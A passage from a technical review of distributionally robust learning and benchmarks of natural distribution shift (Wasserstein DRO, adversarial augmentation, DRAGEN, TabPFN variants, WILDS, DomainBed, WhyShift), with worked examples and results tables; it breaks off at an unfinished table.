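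For example, suppose a model predicts βx, the loss is squared error and the transport cost is (x′ − x)². Let β = 1 and γ = 5, and take a training example with x = 1 and y = 3, which has a loss of 4. The penalised loss is highest at x′ = 0.5, where the loss is 6.25 and the penalty for moving is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so φ = 6.25 − 1.25 = 5. In general, φ is the original loss multiplied by γ/(γ − β²), if β² < γ. This multiplier grows with the size of β, which is why ordinary Wasserstein DRO shrank every coefficient in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

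In the same example, wrong labels can make the method learn the wrong slope. If the true rule is Y = 3X, the correct label at 0.5 is 1.5, but the moved example keeps the label 3. With γ = 5, the method learns a slope of 1.67 even with unlimited noiseless data, whereas ERM learns the true slope of 3. The method would also learn the true slope with a penalty above 9. Keeping the label is safer in classification, where a small change to the input usually does not change the correct class.

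The moved examples are the worst case of a particular ball. Let Q* be the distribution that results from moving every training example to its best z′, and let ρ* be the average cost of those moves. Q* maximises the penalised objective, so for any other distribution Q,

E_Q[ℓ] − γ W(Q, P) ≤ E_{Q*}[ℓ] − γρ*

If Q is within a distance ρ* of P, its expected loss is no higher than that of Q*. A developer who uses the penalty therefore still solves a DRO problem over a ball, but learns the ball's radius only afterwards.

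The argument depends on finding the best z′. Sinha and colleagues prove that gradient ascent finds it efficiently if the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, which means the ball is small. The search is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink, so they recommend smooth activations. With a small γ, the method is a heuristic without guarantees.

They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by altering the test images to cause errors. All the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ERM network. Their method did best when the alterations were small, but other heuristics did better when they were large. On unaltered images, every method, including ERM, was at least 99% accurate. The test alterations are a constructed shift much like the one used in training, so success against them is weak evidence about other shifts.

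### Measuring distance by features

Recolouring a digit changes many of its pixels but not its identity, so the distance between pixels is a poor measure of how much an image has really changed. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use the distance between the features in the network's last hidden layer. Writing g(x) for these features, the cost of moving x to x′ is ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖², or infinity if the label changes. Their algorithm works as follows:

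1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps.
2. Draw images from the dataset and alter each one by gradient ascent on its loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat this K times, then train the network on the enlarged dataset.

If the ascent in step 2 succeeds, the altered images approximate the worst case within a Wasserstein ball around the original images. But they are the worst case only for the network as it was when they were generated, and the original images stay in the dataset, making up half of it after one round. The method therefore uses the worst case to choose new examples, but its final training minimises the average loss over old and new ones.

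For large γ, the alteration moves the features by about 1/γ times the gradient of the loss. This gradient is close to zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, so the new examples differ most from the originals when the network was unsure or wrong.

Volpi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other collections. SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and USPS (digits from mail) are natural shifts because their images were collected from the real world. MNIST-M (MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds) and SYN (computer-generated digits) are constructed shifts. The table shows percentage accuracy with γ = 1.

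| Test digits | ERM | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

Volpi and colleagues also tried ten other values of the penalty γ, making 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds. Accuracy on USPS was below ERM's in every combination. On the other three collections, it was above ERM's in 130 of 132 comparisons, with the largest gains between four and six points. They attribute the loss on USPS to its similarity to MNIST, since a method that prepares for distant shifts can lose some accuracy on near ones.

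Raising γ from a millionth to ten thousand should in theory shrink the alterations to almost nothing, but it had little effect on accuracy. The small, fixed number of gradient steps probably limited the alterations more than the penalty did. The low sensitivity to γ makes the method easier to use, because a developer without target data can't tune γ. It also casts doubt on whether the added images match the ball that γ implies.

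The developer may not have to choose a single γ. Volpi and colleagues trained seven networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the network that was most confident. This raised accuracy further on every collection except USPS. They compared their method with ADDA, which adapts a network using unlabelled images from the target. ADDA was far better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

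The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-rendered street scenes. The network labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the kinds of object. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 highway scenes from one season, time of day or type of weather. They tested on a modern city and an old European town, each in five conditions. The table shows averages over these ten test sets after one round of augmentation.

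| Training scenes | ERM | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Highway, winter | 15.9 | 19.4 |

The gain was largest for night scenes, probably because ERM had trained the network only on dark images. Augmentation also raised the score by three to four points after training on the city at dawn, in fog or at night, but lowered it by about two points after training on the city in spring. These shifts are larger than those in Sinha and colleagues' tests, but they are also constructed, and the best scores are still low.

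### Random and deliberately difficult simulations

In robotics, developers can use a simulator to calculate labels instead of assuming them. If a developer changes the shape of a mug, the simulator calculates whether the robot lifts the new mug, so nobody has to assume that the old grasp still works. The developer still has to assume that the simulated physics is accurate and that the simulated objects resemble real ones.

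Domain randomisation varies settings such as texture, lighting and shape at random and trains the robot's policy (the rule that turns what its sensors detect into actions) on the results. If ν is the distribution of random settings and C_e(π) is the cost of policy π in environment e, it solves

minimise over π: E_{e∼ν}[C_e(π)]

This approach optimises average performance across random variations rather than worst-case performance, in the hope that the real world will look like another such variation. A wider range of settings is more likely to include real-world conditions, but it may also contain many unrealistic or irrelevant environments. In object grasping, for example, varying the colour of objects is less useful than varying their shape.

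*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) introduces DRAGEN, which searches for realistic environments where the policy does badly. DRAGEN uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an environment into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and another reconstructs the environment from that code. Changing the code slightly tends to produce a plausible variation, such as a mug with a smaller opening, whereas changing points on the mug's surface directly might produce a shape that no real object has.

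The simulator can't provide gradients, so DRAGEN also trains a network to predict the policy's cost from the latent code. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy in every environment in the dataset and record its cost.
2. Train the autoencoder and the cost predictor together on these results.
3. Move the latent codes of some existing environments by gradient ascent on predicted cost minus a penalty for distance, until the predicted cost has risen by a fifth of its range.
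4. Turn the new codes into environments, add them to the dataset and train the policy on all of them.

A limit on how steeply the predicted cost can change keeps environments with very different costs far apart in the latent space, so the distance between codes reflects differences that matter for the task. The search in step 3 approximates the worst case within a Wasserstein ball around the latent codes, but step 4 trains on the average over the whole dataset, as Volpi and colleagues' method does.

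Ren and Majumdar first tested DRAGEN on the task of swinging a simulated pendulum upright using a camera pointed at a picture. In one version, the picture contained an ellipse, and they constructed a shift by changing its size or position in the test pictures. On a scale where 0 means the pendulum never moves and 1 matches a policy that knows the pendulum's true position, DRAGEN scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than training without augmentation in all four tests.

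In the other version, the picture was a handwritten digit. Training used MNIST and testing used the more cursive USPS, so the shift came from real differences in handwriting. The average reward over seven digits was 0.73 for DRAGEN and 0.67 for training without augmentation. Moving latent codes at random instead of searching for difficult environments gave 0.68, about the same as adding patterned noise to the pictures, so the autoencoder alone contributed little. Removing the limit on steepness but keeping the search gave 0.66, so searching helped only when the latent space was suitably organised.

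The second task was to grasp objects, first in simulation and then with a real robot arm. The training set contained 255 simulated objects of various kinds. Ren and Majumdar compared DRAGEN with domain randomisation, which built objects by joining simple shapes at random, and with EGAD, an existing set of varied but mostly unrealistic objects. The simulated test used objects from new categories with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The real test used 40 household objects and three trained policies for each method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

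| Method | Training objects | New simulated objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.0 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Domain randomisation | 86.6 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| EGAD | 87.5 | 83.1 | 90.8 |
| DRAGEN | 91.1 | 87.7 | 96.7 |

The test on real objects is a natural shift, because the training objects, images and physics were all simulated. In that test, DRAGEN succeeded on eight more grasps out of 120 than domain randomisation did.

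Ren and Majumdar argue that random objects can hinder training. They cite an earlier study by Tobin and colleagues, in which policies trained on random objects were worse at grasping realistic objects than policies trained on the same number of realistic ones. Their own results partly support this, since adding random objects lowered success on the training set but raised it on new simulated objects and real ones. Unrealistic objects therefore seem better than no additional objects, though less useful than realistic ones. The comparison with DRAGEN doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because DRAGEN's objects were also chosen to be difficult.

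### Pretraining on artificial datasets that drift

The methods so far produce variations on the developer's own problem. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one network on millions of artificial datasets unrelated to the problem it will later solve. The network is designed to classify rows from later periods in tables where each row has a date or other time index.

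The generator makes each dataset from a structural causal model, a network of variables in which each variable depends on its causes and on random noise. It first draws a random set of variables and causal links. To calculate each variable, it multiplies the variable's causes by the weights on their links, adds the results and the noise, and passes the total through a random function. It then picks some variables as the inputs and another as the label. Running the model again with new noise gives another row of the dataset.

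A second causal model adds drift by taking the time index as input and outputting changes to some of the first model's weights. Because one model produces all the changes, several links can shift together, and the shifts can be curved or repeat over time. A changed link can cause a covariate shift, a conditional shift or both. The same causal model generates inputs and labels, so every label is correct for its dataset.

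For each artificial dataset D, the network receives labelled rows from earlier periods and has to predict the labels of held-out rows. Training solves

minimise over q: E[−log q(y | x, t, D)]

where x is the input, t is its time index and the expectation covers all the datasets that the generator can produce. The best possible q is the Bayesian prediction, which averages over every drifting causal model, giving more weight to those that fit D well. If a feature's effect on the label has grown each year, models in which it keeps growing will fit well, so the prediction can extrapolate the trend. This training minimises an average over simulated datasets. It includes neither a worst case nor a balancing penalty.

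To use the network on a real table, the developer supplies all the labelled rows and the new rows, with their time indices. The network then makes its predictions in a single pass, without changing its parameters. Training and prediction together averaged 10.9 seconds in Helli and colleagues' tests, and the method has no settings to tune for each dataset.

Helli and colleagues tested their network on eight artificial datasets with constructed shifts and ten real ones with natural shifts over time. They compared it with methods including TabPFN trained without drift, boosted decision trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost, and methods designed for shifts over time. Across the 18 datasets, the network's average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competitor, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. They report that it beat the other methods on both kinds of dataset, but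 almost half of the datasets in these averages are artificial and may suit a network that learned from artificial drift.

Ordinary TabPFN is a particularly useful comparison because it also learns from artificial causal models, but its generator has no drift. If the method outperforms it, that is evidence that simulating drift helped, not just pretraining. The method is much less suited to sudden shifts that earlier periods give no sign of. Helli and colleagues concentrate on small and moderately sized tables because the network has to process the whole training set at once.

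### Guided diffusion for tables

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* describes a 2026 method called IGDPR, which generates new rows for an existing table. A standard generator imitates its training data, so it mostly produces more of what is already common. IGDPR tries to add rows in sparse regions where a model's predictions are still reliable. It assumes covariate shift, and works in four stages:

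1. It divides the training data into environments, using known operating conditions or clusters of similar rows.
2. It trains an autoencoder whose latent codes also have to predict the label. The training loss includes the V-REx penalty.
3. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic latent codes through many small steps. During generation, each step also moves the code towards a chosen label, away from crowded regions and towards plausible data.
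4. It groups the real and generated rows into 10 or 20 clusters, gives each cluster a weight and trains the final model on the weighted rows.

The generated label is correct only if the second-stage label predictor is right about the new row. Any mistakes the predictor makes in sparse regions, where it has the least data to learn from, can enter the training set.

The total weight of cluster k is

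1 / ( (task loss + invariance loss)^β × density^γ )

which the method divides equally among the cluster's rows. Rows in small or sparse clusters therefore count for more. But with β = 1, doubling a cluster's losses halves its weight, which is the opposite of what DRO does. This protects the model from bad synthetic rows, much as DORO does by discarding outliers, but it may also neglect a real group that is hard to predict. IGDPR balances losses across environments when it learns the latent codes, then minimises a weighted average when it trains the final model. It has no worst-case step.

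The experiments compared five data-generation settings, one of which generated no data, and four ways of weighting the data. Gas Sensor contains chemical sensor readings from 36 months, and the experiments train on the first five batches and test on the next five. Scania contains truck failures, and MetroPT-3 contains sensor readings from changing modes of operation. These three datasets have natural shifts, while the shift in C-MAPSS is constructed because its engine failures are simulated. The table shows percentage accuracy for Gas Sensor, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged over classes for Scania, and mean squared error for MetroPT-3. TabDDPM is an ordinary diffusion model for tabular data.

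| Generated data and weighting | Gas Sensor | Scania | MetroPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 64.8 | 0.871 | 0.261 |
| None, cluster weights | 66.2 | 0.879 | 0.260 |
| TabDDPM, equal weights | 66.5 | 0.882 | 0.242 |
| TabDDPM, cluster weights | 67.2 | 0.889 | 0.237 |
| Guided diffusion, equal weights | 68.0 | 0.885 | 0.246 |
| Guided diffusion, cluster weights (IGDPR) | 69.1 | 0.895 | 0.231 |

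IGDPR had the best average on every measure and dataset. On Gas Sensor, it gained 4.3 points over training on the original data with equal weights, and guided diffusion accounted for most of the gain. The standard deviation across five runs was about half a point. IGDPR beat TabDDPM with the same cluster weights by 1.9 points.

Gas Sensor also shows that weighting training data to match an unrepresentative sample can reduce accuracy. One competing method weighted the data to match the validation set, which did not resemble the later batches, and accuracy without generated data fell from 64.8% to 44.1%. However, this dataset may not have only a covariate shift. As a sensor ages, the same reading may come to indicate a different gas, which would be a conditional shift.

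The results for predicting numerical values deserve less trust. On C-MAPSS, the mean squared error fell by 1.2%, from 2,069 to 2,045, but R², the share of variance that the model explains, rose from 0.82 to 0.87, when a 1.2% fall on the same test data would raise it by only about 0.002. The root-mean-square error is about 45 in the main results but about 108 in a separate test of the balancing penalty, and there is no explanation for the difference. In that test, the penalty reduced the error from 111.5 to 107.6. A similar test on MetroPT-3 showed no clear pattern beyond the variation between runs.

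None of the 20 combinations used DRO or group DRO, even though Gas Sensor's batches could have served as groups. The experiments therefore support guided generation over ordinary generation, but don't show whether guided generation is better than minimising the worst loss over the original batches.

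## What tests on natural shifts show

On natural shifts, neither group DRO nor the balancing penalties have consistently beaten ERM. The clearest exception is when the proportions of known groups change and all of those groups were present in the training data. Five large benchmarks from 2020 to 2023 showed this pattern, and results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support it.

### Why a natural shift is a harder test

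Researchers who construct a shift choose what changes. Slavutsky and Benjamini, for example, reversed the proportions of a single attribute, which is the kind of shift their method targets. Two real hospitals may differ in their patients, scanners and diagnostic criteria at once. P(X) and P(Y|X) can then change together, and some new inputs may lie outside the training support. A method that handles only one of these changes may help little.

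The effect of a natural shift is also harder to measure, since a model may do worse on new data only because those data are harder to predict. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs, which is harder in regions where the wheat grows more densely. To account for this, they trained one model on the original training regions and another on a mixture that included the test regions, then tested both on the same images. The first model scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so the shift itself accounts for about 14 points.

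A similar check on police stops in New York had a different result. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly across racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst performance did not reduce the differences. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Group DRO could do harm here, as it did in the example where B had noisy labels.

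### Ten datasets in WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, IRM and CORAL, a method that penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features. They chose the settings using validation data with a shift similar to, but separate from, the test shift, such as photographs from another set of cameras. The scores in the table are percentages, except for the wealth task, which uses a correlation. The first column of scores shows ERM's performance without the shift, and the others show performance under it.

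| Task and measure | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras (F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in new batches of cells (accuracy) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Activity of new molecules (average precision) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
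| Wheat in new regions (accuracy) | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use in later years (worst-region accuracy) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth in new countries (worse of urban and rural) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reviews by new users (10th percentile of accuracy) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
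| Code in new repositories (accuracy) | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The comparison between methods used a slightly different wheat test set, which is why ERM's score there is 51.2% instead of 49.6%.

Group DRO scored below ERM on nine of the ten datasets, although some of the differences, such as those on the tumour and review datasets, are within the variation between runs. Group DRO protects against mixtures of its training groups, but most of these datasets test the model on new environments, such as a new hospital, which may not resemble any such mixture.

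Group DRO fails in another way on the land-use data. All the regions appear in training, but the accuracy gap between them appears only on images from later years. Group DRO gives more weight to regions with high training loss, and those losses did little to identify the regions where accuracy would later be low.

The exception is the toxic comments dataset, CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Every demographic group appears in training, and the worst group is a minority. CORAL and IRM gained about 10 points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to oversampling the minority in their versions of both methods. Oversampling alone therefore seems to achieve about 70% of group DRO's improvement.

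Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because a method can look very good against a weak ERM model. On the same dataset, Zhai and colleagues' ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 64.6%. This is almost nine points higher than the ERM result here, and that difference is more than half the size of group DRO's gain.

These results don't rule out balancing. Wald and colleagues' calibration penalty raised worst-region accuracy on the land-use data from 32.6% to 44.2%, closing about 70% of the gap to the 48.6% that ERM reached when its training data included later years. That gain came from fine-tuning the top layers of an existing network, whereas the methods in the table trained the whole network on their own objectives.

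Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance for the WILDS benchmark, so its results overstate the harm a typical natural shift does. They found only modest drops for many other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, including shifts over time and between product categories.

### Simple balancing and retraining the last layer

Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple balancing can compete with group DRO. One version, group-balanced subsampling, discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, then trains with ERM. On Waterbirds, this would leave four groups of 56 images, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting or oversampling the groups keeps all the images but repeats the same few rare examples many times. Other versions balance the classes instead, so they don't need group labels.

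Kirichenko and colleagues proposed training a network with ERM, then keeping its features fixed and retraining only the last layer on data in which the groups are balanced. This can work if ERM has learned the useful features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones. It requires much less balanced data than training a whole network, because the last layer has far fewer parameters.

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, equal sampling achieved most of group DRO's gain on pictures but none of it on sentences. Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, SubpopBench, in which they trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods, including group DRO, CVaR, resampling and last-layer retraining. The 12 datasets included three of chest X-rays, one of clinical notes, and constructed tests such as Waterbirds. They distinguished four types of shift: spurious correlations, attribute imbalance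 (some values of an attribute are rare in training), class imbalance (some labels are rare) and attribute generalisation (some values of an attribute are missing from training).

Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improve performance on small groups for some types of shift but not others. The WILDS results fit this finding. Group DRO helped on CivilComments, which Yang and colleagues classify as having attribute and class imbalance, but failed on tasks with new cameras or hospitals, which resemble attribute generalisation.

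Yang and colleagues also found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, such as precision, the proportion of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,050 patients are ill, and a model correctly classifies 60% of the ill patients and 95% of the healthy ones. It identifies 30 ill patients and raises 50 false alarms. A second model that correctly classifies 80% of each group identifies 40 ill patients but raises 200 false alarms. Accuracy on the worse group rises from 60% to 80%, while precision falls from 38% to 17%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

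### How the choice of settings changes the results

Every robust method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. Its benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on all but one environment, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every environment. They compared ERM with eight other methods, tried 20 random settings for each, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

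They tested three rules for selecting a model. The first picks the model with the highest accuracy on new examples from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on average in the omitted environments. The third uses labelled examples from the test environment, so it isn't available when the shift is unknown. The table gives percentage accuracy in the order ERM / IRM / group DRO.

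| Data for choosing settings | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 / 66.0 / 65.5 | 52.0 / 51.8 / 52.0 | 47.2 / 47.9 / 47.0 |
| Omitted training environments | 63.8 / 62.9 / 61.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 / 32.2 | 46.2 / 44.0 / 42.5 |
| Test environment | 68.9 / 69.2 / 68.4 | 58.5 / 70.2 / 61.2 | 52.7 / 50.9 / 53.1 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO trails ERM under the first rule mainly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, Group DRO averaged 70.9% and ERM averaged 71.3%.

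IRM has a higher average than ERM only when the settings are chosen with test data, and that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the shift is constructed. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. On the camera traps, choosing ERM's settings with test data raises its accuracy by 5.5 points, while under the first rule no method beats ERM by more than about two points. A comparison that chose a new method's settings with test data and ERM's with training data could therefore show a large but meaningless advantage for the new method.

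Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ERM beat the best published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, ERM reached 67.5%, compared with an earlier best of 65.5%. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. The older methods might have improved with the same changes, so the comparison mainly shows that earlier papers used weak versions of ERM.

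Two of DomainBed's seven datasets, one of coloured digits and one of rotated digits, have clearly constructed shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard the other five as natural, but Koh and colleagues say that shifts such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs are made by combining disparate data. The camera-trap dataset is the closest to a problem that a developer would face.

The two benchmarks also gave different results on which validation data works best. In DomainBed, ordinary validation data from the training environments worked better than omitting whole environments from training and validating on those. In WILDS, validation data with a separate shift worked at least as well as ordinary validation data. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because WILDS usually has many more environments, while DomainBed has a few that can be very different from each other. In DomainBed,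 omitting one of three training environments also removes much of the training data.

Group labels can also guide the choice of settings. Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to tune DRO without them, but Yang and colleagues report that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels, is surprisingly effective. This method should work best when the neglected group makes up much of one class, and it could miss a group that is a small part of every class.

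### Artificial and natural changes to images

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to artificial changes, such as altered pixels, predicts robustness to natural ones. They tested many existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They argue that measures of robustness should control for ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that is more accurate before a shift will usually also be more accurate after it.

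Suppose classifiers with an ordinary accuracy of 75% usually score 60% on a new set of photographs, and those with 80% usually score 64%. A classifier that scores 75% ordinarily and 63% on the new photographs is more robust than expected. One that scores 80% and 64% is only as robust as expected, even though it is more accurate on the new photographs.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Only training on more diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts. Other interventions often failed on natural shifts.

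Other studies suggest that artificial changes help when they resemble the real shift. Koh and colleagues cite one study in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on photographs with real blur, and another in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Training on Volpi and colleagues' altered digits helped on house numbers but not on digits from mail.

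### Fifteen prediction tasks from tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The best standard decision-tree model lost between 1.3 points of accuracy (predicting income in new regions) and 34.5 points (predicting students' answers at new schools).

The methods tested included CVaR and chi-squared DRO, two versions of group DRO, IRM and V-REx. None consistently beat standard models such as XGBoost and LightGBM. Some robust methods reduced the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but they were also less accurate before the shift. A smaller gap doesn't always mean better accuracy after the shift. For example, if a method lowers accuracy before the shift from 85% to 82% and leaves accuracy after the shift at 75%, the gap shrinks from ten points to seven.

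Five of the tasks have only one training environment, so group DRO over environments and the usual balancing penalties don't apply. These tasks include predicting whether borrowers repay a home equity loan, where accuracy fell by 22.6 points, and whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, where it fell by 14.5. Simulated environments could be most useful for tasks like these, but none of the 19 methods balances performance across simulated environments.

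Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy before the shift and the change in label proportions together explain 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. This doesn't mean that label shift causes the drop in accuracy, since a change in P(Y|X) usually changes P(Y) too, and the methods designed for label shift did not eliminate the drop.

They also found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift, across all 15 tasks together. Part of this correlation probably arises because some tasks are easier than others in both conditions. That makes it weaker evidence that the most accurate model on a given task before the shift will also be the most accurate afterwards.

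### How often natural shifts are covariate shifts

To find out what kind of shift causes a loss of accuracy, it is necessary to separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the model's errors on inputs that are common in both the training and the target data. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under each. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both, so the method defines a shared distribution S with density

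s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high only where p and q are both high. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part covers inputs that were already hard in training and become more common. The second keeps the inputs the same and changes how labels depend on them, so it measures the effect of conditional shift. The third covers inputs that are rare or absent in training.

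For example, suppose A makes up 90% of the training inputs and 50% of the target inputs, and B makes up the rest. The model's error on B stays at 40%, but its error on A rises from 10% to 20% because the rule for A has changed. Total error rises from 13% to 30%. The shared distribution has about 79% A, so the conditional part is 0.79 × 10, or 7.9 points. The two covariate parts are 3.2 and 5.9 points. Conditional shift accounts for 47% of the 17-point rise.

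Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish target inputs from training inputs. They use its probabilities to reweight each dataset into a sample from S. The method needs some labelled target data, but less than training a new model would.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to five tabular datasets as part of a benchmark called WhyShift. The table shows the paper's seven main examples for an XGBoost model. The last column gives the R² between accuracy before and after the shift across 22 methods, each with 200 settings. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

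| Shift and outcome predicted | Loss of accuracy, points | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá, length of taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon, severity of accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
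| New York 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians, income (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Conditional shift caused most of the drop in accuracy in all five comparisons between places. Covariate shift caused most of it only in the comparison over time and in the constructed example. In those two cases, accuracy before the shift also predicted accuracy afterwards much better.

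The overall figures are less clear. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that conditional shift is the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs with losses above eight points, but elsewhere give 87.2% for what seems to be the same quantity. Both passages also seem to misstate the number of such pairs, because 169 is the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, and at least one of these, New York in 2010 and 2017, has a loss below eight points.

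Even the lower figure suggests that severe natural shifts in tabular data are rarely pure covariate shifts. But it leaves out mild shifts and covers only economic and traffic data, so it doesn't show how common covariate shifts are in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect less conditional shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

Whether a shift is conditional also depends on which inputs the developer recorded. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added a measure of English proficiency to the income data, the drop in performance from California to Puerto Rico shrank from about ten points to two. People with the same education and occupation had different incomes in the two places partly because of language. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for South Dakota.

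The method of Cai and colleagues can also count errors as covariate shift when no reweighting of the training data could correct them. This happens with inputs that never occur in training, because any error on them falls into the third part of the formula.

Some common tests involve little conditional shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in datasets such as Adult and COMPAS and tested them on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which compares a model's error with that of the best model for the target group. For instance, errors of 20% and 16% give a relative regret of 0.20/0.16 − 1, or 25%. Relative regret was small on these datasets, so a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. Success on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle shifts that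 require a different prediction rule.

### Robust methods in WhyShift

CVaR and chi-squared DRO, versions of both that discard outliers, and group DRO were competitive in three of the seven examples (Hawaii, Bogotá and the constructed age shift). They did worse in the others, including the New York comparison, where covariate shift dominated, so the share of covariate shift didn't predict where DRO would do well. XGBoost performed about the same with group balancing or reweighting as it did alone.

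This is a weak test of group DRO in particular. The groups were the two sexes in the census data and hours of the day in the traffic data, whereas the main shifts were between places. Equalising a model's treatment of men and women can't be expected to protect it against a difference between California and Puerto Rico. The DRO methods also used neural networks while the balancing methods used XGBoost, so a difference in their results could come from the type of model.

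For the shift to Puerto Rico, Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing settings. When the validation data came from California, it made little difference whether they chose by average accuracy, the gap between subgroups or worst-subgroup accuracy. Choosing with data from Puerto Rico substantially improved DRO and the tree models, but not the balancing methods. Group labels are evidently much less useful when the groups don't correspond to the shift.

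A developer with target data can also train on them. In the same example, adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico worked better than adding a random sample of the same size when those people came from the part of the population where the two places' rules differed most, such as college-educated women in certain professions.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later expanded the benchmark. The 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 settings. It confirms that conditional shift is the most common kind in these data and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The model type and choice of settings affected DRO's performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. This supports the suspicion that some apparent differences between robust methods are really differences between models.

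### Recent tests and pretrained models

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results that are a little more favourable to DRO. It compares methods that do not use the true group labels on five tabular datasets. The table shows average scores over the five.

| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
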